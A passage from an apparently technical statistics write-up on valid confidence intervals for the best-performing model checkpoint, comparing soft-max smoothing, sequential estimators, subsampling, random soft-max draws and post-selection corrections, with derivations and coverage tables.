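Some earlier researchers smoothed the maximum with a different function, the log-sum-exp or softplus:

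(1/β) × log[exp(β × Q(1, x)) + … + exp(β × Q(K, x))]

If all K checkpoints have the same expected label q, this function equals q + log(K)/β, while the soft-max average equals q for every β because its weights add up to one.

Suppose two checkpoints tie exactly on half of the prompts, and their gaps on the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 20 points. The smoothing biases are then as follows, in points:

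| β | Soft-max | Softplus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.1 | +5.2 |
| 30 | −0.22 | +1.4 |
| 100 | −0.02 | +0.37 |

An average of 10,000 labels with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. At β = 100, the softplus bias would then reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 89%, while the soft-max bias would have almost no effect. Nearly all of the softplus bias at β = 100 comes from the exact ties, and the bias from ties shrinks only in proportion to 1/β. To make it negligible compared with the standard error, β would have to grow faster than √n, but the next calculation shows that it cannot.

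Intervals based on softplus can be made wider to allow for the bias. Whitehouse and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind, by Goldberg and colleagues, had to be conservative when some patients did not respond to treatment.

### The range for β and the accuracy of Q

The interval is valid if both remaining errors shrink faster than the standard error, which is proportional to 1/√n. The smoothing bias does so if β grows faster than n^(1/(2(1+δ))). The error left after the correction does so if

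error in Q is of smaller order than n^(−1/4) × β^(−1/2)

where the error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and the true Q. If β grew as fast as √n, this error would have to shrink faster than 1/√n, which is generally impossible. The growth of β therefore has to be

faster than n^(1/(2(1+δ))) but slower than √n

For δ = 1 and n = 10,000, that puts β between the orders of 10 and 100. These are growth rates with unknown constants, so they do not guarantee that any particular value, such as β = 30, will work. They also assume labels on a fixed scale, here 0 to 1.

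The table shows how the requirements change with δ. The accuracy required of Q assumes that β is only just above its lower limit.

| δ | β must grow faster than | Order at n = 10,000 | Error in Q must shrink faster than | Order at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | n^(1/3) | 22 | n^(−5/12) | 0.022 |
| 1 | n^(1/4) | 10 | n^(−3/8) | 0.032 |
| 2 | n^(1/6) | 4.6 | n^(−1/3) | 0.046 |

Many problems without a kink require only that the error shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at this sample size. Smoothing requires it to shrink faster still. That could be hard to achieve for open-ended prompts, because the developer's model has to predict a checkpoint's average rating to within a few points from the prompt alone.

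Another condition applies to the product of the errors in Q and in the correction weights g_k/p. If the developer knows p, this condition adds no new requirement, because the weights then depend only on Q and their error is at most proportional to β times the error in Q.

Chen and colleagues make the estimation easier by taking one option as a baseline and assuming that the advantage of any other option over it is a linear function of known features. The choice then depends only on the coefficients of that function, and their errors shrink as 1/√n. In the 2026 paper, the single-decision version of this method does not restrict the baseline's expected outcome. For checkpoints, this would allow prompt difficulty to vary in any way, as long as the differences between checkpoints follow the linear form. Chen and colleagues needed smoothing even to estimate the coefficients for the first of their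 two treatments, because the value of that treatment depends on the best choice of the second.

### What the theorem guarantees

When these conditions hold and the outcomes are bounded, the error in the estimate is approximately normal with mean zero, and the interval's coverage for V* approaches 95%. This holds for any share of prompts with exact ties. Ties cause no smoothing bias, and they do not make the estimate unstable, because the conditions imply that β × (error in Q) goes to zero. The estimated weights of tied checkpoints therefore become equal as n grows, whereas a rule that picks the apparent best would keep switching between them.

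In large samples, the estimator behaves as if the developer had measured the performance of a rule that always chooses the best checkpoint and breaks ties uniformly at random. If almost every prompt has a unique best checkpoint, no regular estimator can be more precise, and the interval is as narrow as if the developer had known in advance which checkpoint was best for each prompt.

The theorem keeps the distribution of prompts and labels fixed as n grows, so it is compatible with Hirano and Porter's impossibility result. Its near-tie condition describes how gaps vary across prompts. The next section discusses what remains of that condition when the developer wants one overall winner.

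The same approach works for other averages of a maximum. Whitehouse and colleagues apply it to the calibration error of a predictive model. This error is the average absolute difference between a prediction and the mean outcome of the cases that receive that prediction. The absolute difference between a and b is the larger of a − b and b − a, which tie wherever the model is perfectly calibrated.

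### Coverage in simulations

Whitehouse and colleagues tested the interval on simulated data with two treatments, 5,000 cases and 250 repetitions. For 20% of the cases the treatments were exactly tied. The remaining gaps followed the density condition with δ equal to 0.75, 1 or 1.25. Gradient-boosted decision trees estimated Q, logistic regression estimated p, and the data were in five groups. The formula for β was

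β = 1.5 × n^(1/(2(1+δ))) × log(log(n))

The last factor makes β grow slightly faster than its lower limit. At n = 5,000, the formula gives β ≈ 37, 27 and 21 for the three values of δ, compared with √n ≈ 71.

| True δ | Coverage with the correct δ in the formula | 95% interval for the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93.2% | 89.4% to 95.7% |
| 1 | 93.2% | 89.4% to 95.7% |
| 1.25 | 92.0% | 88.0% to 94.8% |

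Coverage is near 95% but probably a little below it, at least for δ = 1.25, where β was smallest. A developer does not know δ, so Whitehouse and colleagues also tested the formula with wrong values. With errors of 0.1 in either direction, coverage was between 91.6% and 93.2%. With larger errors, coverage could fall well below 95% when the assumed δ was much too high, because β was then too small, but it generally remained adequate when the assumed δ was too low. The researchers therefore recommend choosing a larger β when in doubt, provided that the model of Q is accurate enough.

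In another simulation, with linear treatment effects and no exact ties, coverage was 94.4% and hardly depended on β.

These tests had only two options and five numerical characteristics per case, so estimating Q was much easier than it would be for 20 checkpoints and prompts written in ordinary language. They also give no interval lengths and no comparison with other methods. How to choose β from the data remains an open problem.

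### Alternatives that refit the models many times

Two earlier methods handle ties without smoothing the maximum. Both estimate the best rule repeatedly on different parts of the data. A developer using either method would have to refit the model of Q each time, which takes a lot of computation if that model is a large neural network, though the checkpoints and their labelled responses stay the same.

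The method of Luedtke and van der Laan goes through the data in order:

1. Estimate the best rule from an initial batch of cases.
2. Use the next batch to measure how well that rule performs.
3. Add that batch to the data, estimate the rule again and measure it on the following batch.
4. When the data run out, average the measurements, with less weight on the noisier ones.

Each measurement uses a rule that depends only on earlier cases. The rule may keep changing at ties, but it is fixed by the time the next batch arrives, which is enough for the weighted average to be approximately normal. In its simplest form, the method refits the models after every case. Whitehouse and colleagues cite this growing number of refits as its main disadvantage compared with smoothing, which needs only a fixed number. Larger batches can reduce the difference in practice. Luedtke and van der Laan used them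 to fit the rule only 39 times, whether they had 1,000 cases or 4,000.

The sequential method's intervals had close to 95% coverage in all the simulations. Ordinary bootstrap intervals covered the true value only 77% and 65% of the time in two designs with ties and 1,000 cases. Drawing small enough bootstrap samples restored coverage, but the intervals were then 1.5 to 2 times as long as the sequential method's.

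One weakness is that the result depends on the order of the cases. In a design with ties, shuffling the data changed whether the interval contained V* in 6% to 7% of data sets. But the lower end of the interval remains a valid lower bound on V* even if the estimated rules are far from optimal, because no rule can perform better than V*. So a developer who only wants to show that routing could achieve at least a certain performance does not need the condition on near-ties.

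Shi, Lu and Song (2020), in *Breaking the Curse of Nonregularity with Subagging*, avoid the dependence on order by drawing many random subsamples. They estimate the rule on each subsample, evaluate it on the remaining cases and average the results. Their theory requires many more subsamples than cases, and they recommend 4,000 in practice.

The extra computation shortens the interval when there are ties. The table gives the paper's results for 500 cases, first with ties for half of the patients and then with none. The "oracle" is an idealised method that is given an optimal rule in advance. Interval lengths are in points.

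| Method | Coverage, ties | Length, ties | Coverage, no ties | Length, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many subsamples | 93.6% | 11.2 | 95.3% | 11.1 |
| Sequential | 94.1% | 12.8 | 93.9% | 11.5 |
| Oracle | 94.0% | 13.1 | 95.4% | 11.2 |
| Single split | 93.7% | 17.1 | 94.7% | 15.4 |

A method can do better than an oracle that knows an optimal rule. The oracle assigns all tied patients the same treatment, so its estimate for them relies mainly on those who received that treatment. Averaging over many estimated rules divides the tied patients between the treatments and uses the outcomes of both groups. Soft-max smoothing gives both options equal weight at a tie, so it should have a similar advantage when they are equally common in the data.

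Unequal weights can be better than equal ones. Suppose checkpoint A answered 80% of the prompts and B answered 20%, and their labels are equally noisy. On tied prompts, equal weights produce 56% more variance from label noise than weights of 0.8 and 0.2, because they give B's few labels too much influence. Xu and Guo (2025), in *Optimal Inference of the Mean Outcome under Optimal Treatment Regime*, adjust for this when there are two treatments. They increase the weight on a treatment linearly from 0 to 1 as its estimated advantage crosses a narrow band around zero. One parameter sets the width of the band to keep the bias small, and another sets the weight at an exact tie to minimise the variance.

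Xu and Guo prove that their estimator has the lowest possible large-sample variance in a broad class that includes the method of Shi and colleagues. Their estimator also does not need thousands of refits. Whitehouse and colleagues had left open how precise an estimator can be when there are ties. For a developer comparing two checkpoints, Xu and Guo's method is therefore the more precise choice in theory, but the soft-max estimator can also handle more than two.

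## Whether the smoothing result carries over to one winning checkpoint

A developer who deploys one checkpoint for all prompts has a different target from one who sends each prompt to the checkpoint that handles it best. The two targets take the average and the maximum in opposite orders:

separate choice for each prompt: E[max_k Q(k, X)]

one checkpoint for all prompts: max_k E[Q(k, X)]

In the example with code and prose prompts, the first is 0.68 and the second is 0.62. Both have a kink at ties that smoothing would remove. However, the theorem of Whitehouse and colleagues depends on how gaps vary across prompts, and choosing a single overall winner leaves only K − 1 gaps, one for each checkpoint other than the best. Each gap is a fixed, unknown number, so averaging over prompts cannot make a near-tie between two checkpoints rare.

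Suppose there are two checkpoints and β = 100. If the gap between them varies evenly from 0 to 20 points across prompts, smoothing lowers the average by 0.04 points. If they have a single overall gap of 1.3 points, smoothing lowers the result by 0.28 points. Multiplying β by ten makes the bias 100 times smaller in the first case, but makes the largest possible bias only ten times smaller in the second.

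*Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies soft-max smoothing to sequences of decisions, but it takes the maximum separately in each state. It therefore also leaves open whether the smoothing result holds when selecting a single overall winner.

### What smoothing achieves when the gaps are fixed

The argument in this subsection and the next two is derived from the soft-max formula and is not a published theorem. Suppose again that mean proxy scores equal true performance and that every checkpoint answers all n prompts. The developer computes soft-max weights from the checkpoints' observed average scores and reports the weighted average of those same averages. The target is the highest mean proxy score among the checkpoints. Two errors must be small compared with the standard error, which shrinks like 1/√n.

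One is the smoothing bias. The bound in the previous section shows that, for fixed gaps, this bias shrinks faster than any power of n if β grows faster than log n, and that exact ties still add nothing to it.

The other error comes from noise in the weights. The observed averages are off by about 1/√n, and the soft-max average's curvature is proportional to β, so the bias is of order β/n. This is negligible if β grows more slowly than √n.

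For fixed gaps, the interval is therefore valid when β grows

faster than log n but slower than √n

This range is wider than the one for separate choices, where β had to exceed a power of n. When several checkpoints tie for best, the estimate approaches their plain average, which is often more precise than any one of their scores. With two tied checkpoints and independent errors, the standard error is 29% lower than that of a single score.

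The density condition of Whitehouse and colleagues also holds trivially here, because it restricts only gaps close to zero, and a finite list of fixed positive gaps has a smallest member. But the constants in their bias bound then depend on that smallest gap, which the developer does not know. The result is pointwise valid, but the question is how badly it can fail at a given sample size.

### A counterexample with two checkpoints

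Let the better of two checkpoints have mean m_1 and the other m_1 − Δ. The second checkpoint's soft-max weight is 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), so the smoothed value falls below the best mean by

smoothing bias = Δ / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The bias is zero at a tie and almost zero when βΔ is large. It peaks when Δ = 1.28/β, where it equals 0.278/β.

With 10,000 prompts and scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of one checkpoint's average is 0.005. If β = 20 and the gap is 6.4 points, the smoothing bias is 0.014, or 2.8 standard errors. At exactly this gap, the slopes of the soft-max average are 1 for the better checkpoint and 0 for the other, so the estimate has the same standard error as the better checkpoint's own average. A nominal 95% interval extends only 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it contains the best mean in about 20% of repetitions.

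A gap of 6.4 points is almost 13 standard errors, so the better checkpoint wins practically every time, and the ordinary interval around its score would have had 95% coverage. Smoothing makes this easy case worse in order to fix the difficult case, where the checkpoints are tied.

More checkpoints make the bias larger. If one checkpoint leads 19 others that are tied, the bias peaks at 1.52/β, when the gap is 2.52/β. With β = 20, that is a bias of 7.6 points at a gap of 12.6 points. At that gap, the 19 weaker checkpoints each have a small weight but together have 60% of the total.

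### Why no growth rate for β solves the problem

A developer might hope that β = 20 was just too small for 10,000 prompts, so in the table β grows as 2 × n^(1/4), which is within the range derived above. One column keeps the gap at 6.4 points, and the last uses the gap that gives the largest bias at each sample size. The two checkpoints' errors are independent.

| Prompts | β | Coverage at a gap of 6.4 points | Coverage at the gap with the largest bias |
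|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 40,000 | 28 | 9% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 63 | 45% | 0% |
| 10,000,000 | 112 | 94% | 0% |

At the fixed gap, coverage eventually recovers, as pointwise validity requires, but it first gets worse and needs about ten million prompts to come close to 95%. At the least favourable gap it goes to zero. The same happens for every β that grows more slowly than √n. The largest bias is 0.278/β and the standard error is 0.5/√n, so their ratio is

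0.56 × √n / β

which then grows without limit. For any such β and any large enough sample, there is a gap at which the interval almost never contains the best mean.

If β grows faster than √n, the ratio goes to zero, but the soft-max weights become so sharp that noise alone decides which of two tied checkpoints gets nearly all the weight. The estimate is then the highest observed score again, with its upward bias of 0.56 standard errors at a tie. A β proportional to √n leaves some of each problem at every sample size. For two checkpoints with independent errors and 10,000 prompts, the biases in standard errors are:

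| β | Largest downward bias | Upward bias at an exact tie |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Infinite (argmax) | 0 | 0.56 |

A β between 100 and 200 looks like a tolerable compromise for two checkpoints, but it does not work for a longer list. At β = 200, a tie among 20 independent checkpoints produces an upward bias of nearly 0.9 standard errors. Some bias is unavoidable, since Hirano and Porter proved that every estimator of the highest mean is biased at some gaps near a tie, but smoothing with a slowly growing β makes the bias much larger than necessary.

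Small gaps are also the ones that matter in practice. Namkoong (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood for Nonsmooth Functionals*, studies the highest mean in a fixed list of policies and notes that the usual question is whether the best policy improves on a simple default by enough to justify its cost. Confidence bounds are most useful for that decision when several policies perform about equally well. Assuming a unique winner does not help, because showing that one policy is strictly better than the rest takes the same kind of evidence as the bound.

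Namkoong gives a two-sided interval that does not smooth the maximum. It uses empirical likelihood with a bootstrap that estimates from the data which policies are tied. Like other methods that first test for ties, it is presumably still less reliable when gaps are near the cut-off.

### A lower bound that survives smoothing

Smoothing can only bias the interval downward, because a weighted average of means cannot exceed the highest mean. This makes the interval's upper end too low but leaves its lower end valid as a lower bound. In the example with β = 20, nearly every interval that misses the best mean lies entirely below it.

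*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) turns this into a theorem about one overall winner. Its estimator differs from the one above in a single respect, which is that a prompt never helps to set the weights applied to its own scores:

1. Leave out prompt i and average each checkpoint's scores on the other n − 1 prompts.
2. Turn these averages into soft-max weights.
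3. Use the weights to average the checkpoints' scores on prompt i.
4. Repeat for every prompt and average the n results.
5. Subtract 1.645 standard errors to get a 95% lower bound for the highest mean.

The theorem requires bounded scores, a β that grows more slowly than √n, and a variance that stays above some positive minimum for every weighted average of the checkpoints. It places no condition on the gaps, and the number of checkpoints may grow with n.

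Leaving prompts out does not justify the normal approximation unless the developer also uses soft-max weights. Suppose the developer used the leave-one-out argmax and two checkpoints were tied. Replacing one prompt would then change the leader with probability about 1/√n, and each change would replace one checkpoint's score with the other's. The normal approximation requires the typical effect of replacing one prompt to be of smaller order than 1/√n, and the argmax narrowly misses this requirement. In the paper's simulation, the estimates were visibly not normal.

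Soft-max weighting also failed when no prompts were left out, because the estimates were shifted away from the normal curve. The derivation above suggests that this happens because a lucky prompt raises a checkpoint's average and its weight together, and the effect accumulates over checkpoints. With 20 tied checkpoints, independent errors, 10,000 prompts and β = 50, the upward bias is about 1.1 times the estimate's standard error.

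The margin of 1.645 standard errors does not grow with the number of checkpoints, unlike the margin of a simultaneous interval. However, the smoothing bias lowers the bound and can be large when β is small. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* therefore recommends the largest β that passes a stability check. The check estimates how much one prompt can change the result by comparing the weights after leaving out two different pairs of prompts. When one checkpoint clearly leads, a much larger β passes the check, and most of the smoothing bias disappears.

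### The sequential estimator

A developer can get a similar lower bound without choosing β at all. The sequential method of Luedtke and van der Laan, which the previous section described for choices that vary from case to case, becomes very simple for one overall winner. Luedtke and van der Laan (2016), in *Parametric-Rate Inference for One-Sided Differentiable Parameters*, extend it to the maximum of any list of suitably smooth quantities, which includes a list of mean scores:

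1. Put the prompts in random order and use the first ℓ of them, for example 50, to find an initial leader.
2. Record the leader's score on the next prompt.
3. Add all the checkpoints' scores on that prompt to their running averages, and update the leader.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prompts run out.
5. Average the recorded scores, weighting each by 1/σ_j, where σ_j is the standard deviation of the current leader's scores on the earlier prompts.

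The 95% lower bound is

average − 1.645 × σ̄ / √(n − ℓ)

where σ̄ is the harmonic mean of the σ_j. If all the checkpoints' scores are equally noisy, the weights are equal and σ̄ is their common standard deviation.

As before, the average is approximately normal even if two tied checkpoints keep exchanging the lead. The proof uses a central limit theorem for martingales, which are sequences whose next step has mean zero given everything so far. The weights give each step the same variance.

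The lower bound also remains valid at any gap, since no leader's mean exceeds the best mean.

The upper end of a two-sided interval also requires the average loss from following the wrong leader to shrink faster than 1/√n. It does for a fixed list of checkpoints with fixed means, because a clearly weaker checkpoint leads only for the first few prompts and following a tied one loses nothing. The condition can fail when the gap between a checkpoint and the best one is comparable with the standard error. In an example about correlations, the paper guarantees the upper end only if each candidate is either much less than one standard error behind the best or many standard errors behind it.

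A short calculation for two checkpoints with independent errors shows that, if the method starts from the first prompt, the average loss is at most 0.37 standard errors, reached when the gap between the checkpoints is about 1.8 standard errors. This maximum is the same at every sample size, whereas the largest bias of soft-max smoothing grows without limit relative to the standard error if β grows more slowly than √n. In the simulations of Luedtke and van der Laan, the sequential estimates were too low on average in every design, but quadrupling the initial batch changed coverage by less than a percentage point and lengthened the intervals by only 4%.

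In the running example, with 20 checkpoints, 500 prompts and ℓ = 50, the sequential bound lies 3.9 points below its estimate. A one-sided Bonferroni bound lies 6.3 points below the top score, but chance inflates the top score when the checkpoints have similar means. The table shows the average number of points by which each bound falls below the best mean.

| Situation | Sequential | Bonferroni |
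|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint far ahead | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| All tied, independent errors | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| All tied, half the error variance shared | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| All tied, nine tenths shared | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The sequential bound is better when there is a clear leader or when the checkpoints share most of their errors, as neighbouring checkpoints from one run probably do. The simulations in *Parametric-Rate Inference*, which tested whether any of a long list of predictors was correlated with an outcome, are consistent with this. With 2,000 observations and 30,000 predictors, the sequential method detected real correlations more often than Bonferroni once the predictors were correlated with each other. Bonferroni did slightly better in smaller samples whose noise varied with the predictors, and Luedtke and van der Laan acknowledge that choosing leaders on little data early on noticeably worsens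 the sequential method's performance.

### The best checkpoint's value and the chosen checkpoint's value

All these methods estimate the mean of the best checkpoint, which in a close race may not be the one that the developer deploys.

Suppose a developer compares two checkpoints using 500 prompts, and their means differ by two standard errors, or 4.5 points. If errors are independent, the developer picks the weaker checkpoint in about 8% of repetitions. The interval is for the best mean, which is then 4.5 points above the mean of the released checkpoint, so a valid lower bound for the best mean can easily be above the released checkpoint's mean.

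Luedtke and van der Laan show that their interval also covers the performance of the rule estimated from all the data, provided that this performance converges to a constant faster than 1/√n. When the rule picks one overall winner, this condition holds if all the leading checkpoints have exactly the same mean, or if the gaps are fixed, because the best checkpoint is then almost always chosen once n is large. The condition fails when the gap is about as large as the standard error, because the chosen checkpoint's mean then varies between repetitions by an amount comparable to the interval's width.

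The best mean is the right target for some decisions, such as deciding whether any checkpoint from a training run is good enough to justify a larger evaluation. A developer can use a lower bound on the best mean for this before identifying the checkpoint. A statement about the released model still requires an interval for the chosen checkpoint.

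## Drawing the checkpoint at random with soft-max probabilities

A developer who needs an interval for the released checkpoint can also replace the argmax with a soft-max draw, choosing the checkpoint at random with the soft-max weights as probabilities. The target is then the mean proxy score of the drawn checkpoint. As before, suppose that each checkpoint's mean proxy score equals its true performance.

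The product b = βσ, where σ is the standard error, measures how sharp the draw is relative to the noise. A lead of one standard error multiplies a checkpoint's odds of selection by exp(b), so the odds rise by 11% when b = 0.1 and twentyfold when b = 3.

### How much luck remains in the score

Write each observed average as s_k = m_k + σ × Z_k, with independent standard normal errors Z_k. A small increase in Z_k raises the weight w_k at the rate b × w_k × (1 − w_k). By a standard result called Stein's lemma, the average of Z × f(Z) for a standard normal Z equals the average slope of f. Applying this to each weight and adding up gives the average excess of the drawn checkpoint's score over its real mean:

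bias = b × σ × [1 − average of (w_1² + … + w_K²)]

The square bracket is the chance that two separate draws from the same scores would pick different checkpoints. For K equally good checkpoints and a small b, all the weights are close to 1/K, and the bias is about b × (1 − 1/K) standard errors. The squared weights always sum to at least 1/K, so the bias never exceeds this value, whatever the gaps. If the checkpoints share a fraction r of their error variance, the bias is multiplied by 1 − r.

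A more general bound leads to almost the same number. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) proves that, for any selection rule, the bias is at most

σ × √(2 × I)

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, a measure of how strongly the choice depends on noise. The bound does not need independent errors, only errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For the argmax among K equally good checkpoints with independent errors, I equals log K. With 20 checkpoints the bound is then 2.45 standard errors, compared with an actual bias of 1.87. For a soft-max draw with a small b, I is about b² × (1 − 1/K)/2, which makes the bound b × √(1 − 1/K), or 0.97b for 20 checkpoints. The actual bias is 0.95b.

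The same work explains that soft-max weights are a natural choice because they give the most random draw, meaning the one with the highest entropy, for a given average observed score. Other random rules also reduce the bias. Picking uniformly from the top five of 20 equally good checkpoints leaves a bias of 1.21 standard errors, about a third less than the argmax.

### Why the ordinary interval becomes valid

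The following argument comes directly from the soft-max formula and is not a published theorem. The weight of checkpoint k is proportional to

exp(β × m_k) × exp(b × Z_k)

The first factor depends only on the real means, and the second contains all the noise. The standard error shrinks like 1/√n, so if β grows more slowly than √n, b goes to zero and the second factor goes to one. The draw then behaves as if the developer had picked a checkpoint using the real means alone, before scoring any prompts. A choice that is independent of the noise does not bias the winner's score, so the ordinary interval is valid.

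Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest Z_k. Each probability is within a factor of exp(b × R) of its value without noise, and R does not depend on the means. For a fixed number of checkpoints, coverage therefore approaches 95% uniformly over all sets of gaps, including exact ties and gaps that shrink as n grows.

The coverage also holds conditional on which checkpoint is drawn. With independent errors, the luck in a checkpoint's score averages at most b standard errors over the repetitions in which the draw picks it, even if the checkpoint is weak and rarely picked. Argmax selection, by contrast, picks a weak checkpoint only if its luck makes up for its whole deficit.

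Smoothing failed in the example with two checkpoints 6.4 points apart, 10,000 prompts and β = 20. With a soft-max draw at the same β, b is 0.1, and the ordinary interval around the drawn checkpoint's score covers that checkpoint's mean about 95% of the time. However, the draw picks the weaker checkpoint in 22% of repetitions, which lowers average performance by 1.4 points. This loss is exactly as large as the bias from smoothing, but it is a loss in the performance of the model that the developer releases rather than an error in the estimate.

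### The price of a gentle draw

In the running example, with 20 checkpoints and 500 prompts, b = 0.1 corresponds to β = 4.5. A checkpoint that leads another by 5 points is then only exp(4.5 × 0.05) = 1.25 times as likely to be picked. It would need a lead of 67 points to be 20 times as likely.

There is a general limit on how much observed score a draw gives up. Soft-max weights maximise the average observed score plus 1/β times the entropy of the weights. Putting all the weight on the top checkpoint would give the top score and no entropy, so the soft-max weights must do at least as well on this combined measure. Entropy is never more than log K, and therefore

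top observed score − expected observed score of the draw ≤ log(K)/β

Bakshi and colleagues prove this bound for their version of the draw. With K = 20 and β = 4.5, the bound is 67 points, which guarantees little on a 100-point scale. It is also about twice the worst possible loss for 20 checkpoints, which is 34 points here (1.52/β, from the previous section).

The table compares several values of b in the running example, assuming independent errors. Bias and coverage are for the ordinary interval when all 20 checkpoints are equally good. The last column shows the selected checkpoint's average advantage over a typical one, assuming instead that the real means have a standard deviation of 2.24 points.

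| b | β | Odds from a 5-point lead | Bias in points | Coverage | Gain over a typical checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 95% | 0.2 points |
| 0.5 | 22 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 93% | 1.0 points |
| 1 | 45 | 9.4 | 2.0 | 87% | 1.8 points |
| Infinite (argmax) | Infinite | Infinite | 4.2 | 60% | 3.0 points |

At b = 0.1 the interval is valid mainly because the draw hardly uses the scores. The developer gains only 0.2 points over choosing a checkpoint without the scores. Splitting the prompts in half gains 2.4 points, but the interval is 1.4 times as wide. A larger sample helps if the gaps between checkpoints stay fixed. With 50,000 prompts, b = 0.1 allows β = 45, and a 5-point lead multiplies the odds of being drawn by 9.4. But with that lead and that many prompts, the argmax would almost never be the wrong checkpoint.

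*How much does your data exploration overfit?* finds a similar trade-off in larger simulations. The simulations select 100 results from about 101,000, of which 1,000 have a real effect of between one and five standard errors. When the real effects are at least four standard errors, a soft-max draw with b = 2 is nearly as accurate as taking the top 100 and has much less bias. When they are between one and four standard errors, the draw still reduces bias but picks fewer real effects. At one standard error, both rules mostly pick results with no real effect.

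### Widening the interval for a sharper draw

A developer who wants to use more of the information in the scores needs a larger b and a correction for favoring checkpoints that scored well by luck. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2022) widens the ordinary interval by an amount that depends on how stable the selection is.

The definition of stability compares the actual selection with an imaginary one whose probabilities are fixed in advance. A selection is stable at level η if the data can raise the probability of any choice by at most a factor of exp(η) over the imaginary selection, except on unusual data sets with a total probability of ν. Outside those exceptions, any combination of data and choice is at most exp(η) times as likely as it would be if the choice ignored the data. An interval that misses a preselected checkpoint's mean with probability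 δ × exp(−η) therefore misses the selected checkpoint's mean with probability at most δ + ν.

Their example for the winner's curse adds random noise to every score and picks the checkpoint with the highest noisy score. The noise has a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The interval is centred on the winner's score without the noise. For a 95% interval with 20 checkpoints and δ = ν = 2.5%, the noise has a scale of 6.5/η standard errors. With η = 1, the interval extends 2.60 standard errors, or 5.8 points, on either side.

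A soft-max draw is a selection of the same kind. It is equivalent to adding independent noise of scale 1/β to each score, this time with a Gumbel distribution, and taking the highest. Its stability follows from the definition. In 97.5% of repetitions, no average among 20 is more than 3.23 standard errors from its mean. Errors of that size can change a soft-max probability by at most a factor of exp(2 × 3.23 × b), so η = 6.5b. The draw needs the following half-widths, in standard errors:

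| b | η | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 2.48 |
| 0.26 | 1.7 | 2.82 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.29 |

At b = 0.1, the ordinary half-width of 1.96 already gave 94.9% coverage, so the correction is much larger than necessary. Part of the excess comes from setting aside 2.5% for unusual data sets. Setting aside less would reduce the half-width to about 2.3.

The more serious problem is that the argmax soon becomes the better option as b increases. Zrnic and Jordan cite an earlier correction by Benjamini and colleagues that covers the mean of the argmax winner. For 20 checkpoints with independent errors, its half-width is 2.82 standard errors, compared with 3.02 for Bonferroni. Stability-based widening gives a narrower interval than this correction only when b is below about 0.26. At b = 0.26, a checkpoint that leads another by 5 points is only 1.8 times as likely to be selected.

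Stability is more attractive in other settings. The correction is the same for every selection rule with the same η, so the developer does not have to describe the rule mathematically. The observations also do not have to be independent. At η = 1 the interval is about as wide as if the developer had set aside 43% of the data for selection. In Zrnic and Jordan's simulation of picking the feature most strongly correlated with an outcome, stable selection came closer to the best available feature than data splitting did when both gave intervals of the same width.

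### Why symmetric widening is inefficient

Perry and colleagues object to any method that keeps the interval centred on the winner's score. Selection biases that score upward, so a centred interval has to be widened on both sides to cover an error in one direction. They tested this with the same noisy selection that Zrnic and Jordan use, so that the two approaches differed only in the interval.

Their alternative conditions on the noisy scores and the sign of the noise added to each one. The winner's original score then has a truncated normal distribution, which gives an interval with conditional coverage. When the candidates were equally good, these intervals were much narrower than the stability-based ones for every number of candidates and noise level that Perry and colleagues tried.

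A tighter proof could narrow the stability-based interval, so they also calculated the narrowest symmetric interval that would achieve the required coverage. This ideal interval can't be used in practice because it depends on the true means. With 100 equally good candidates, even it was wider on average than the conditional interval. But in a related problem, choosing the feature with the largest absolute correlation, the ideal symmetric interval was narrower than the conditional one, although no known method attains it.

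Suppose a developer adds normal noise with a standard deviation of one standard error to the score of each of 20 equally good checkpoints and picks the checkpoint with the highest result. The winner's original score is still 1.3 standard errors too high on average. Subtracting the winner's added noise from its original score removes this bias, because the difference is independent of the noisy scores that decided the selection. An interval extending 2.77 standard errors on either side of that difference is valid, and it is as wide as the interval from splitting the prompts in half.

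This objection matters little at b = 0.1, where the midpoint is off by less than a tenth of a standard error. It becomes important when the draw is sharp enough to be useful.

### An exact conditional interval

With a soft-max draw, the developer knows the exact probability of every possible choice. Bakshi and colleagues use this to calculate an interval that corrects for the draw without symmetric widening. They treat the general case in which the developer keeps several winners. For a single winner, the draw works as follows:

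1. Calculate D, the standard deviation of the observed averages across the checkpoints, with a tiny constant included so that it is never zero.
2. Choose q, the largest acceptable expected loss in observed score, in units of D.
3. Set β = log(K)/(q × D) and draw one checkpoint with the soft-max weights.

The rule for β makes the bound on the loss, log(K)/β, equal to q × D. With q = 1, the value used in the simulations, a lead of D makes a checkpoint K times as likely to be picked, so the draw strongly favors high scores. If 20 checkpoints are equally good, D is about one standard error and b is about 3. The drawn checkpoint's score is then too high by roughly 1.6 standard errors on average, not far below the 1.87 for the argmax, so the ordinary interval would fail badly.

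Suppose first that errors are independent, and hold the other checkpoints' scores fixed. Let w_J(u) be the probability that the draw would have picked checkpoint J if its score had been u. Among repetitions in which the draw picks J, its score has the density

f(t) = φ((t − m_J)/σ) × w_J(t) / ∫ φ((u − m_J)/σ) × w_J(u) du

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all values of u. This is Bayes' rule. The normal curve describes how often each score occurs, and w_J describes how often that score leads to selection. The curve is known apart from m_J, so the developer can test each possible value m with the pivot

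F(m) = ∫ up to s_J of φ((u − m)/σ) × w_J(u) du / ∫ over all u of the same expression

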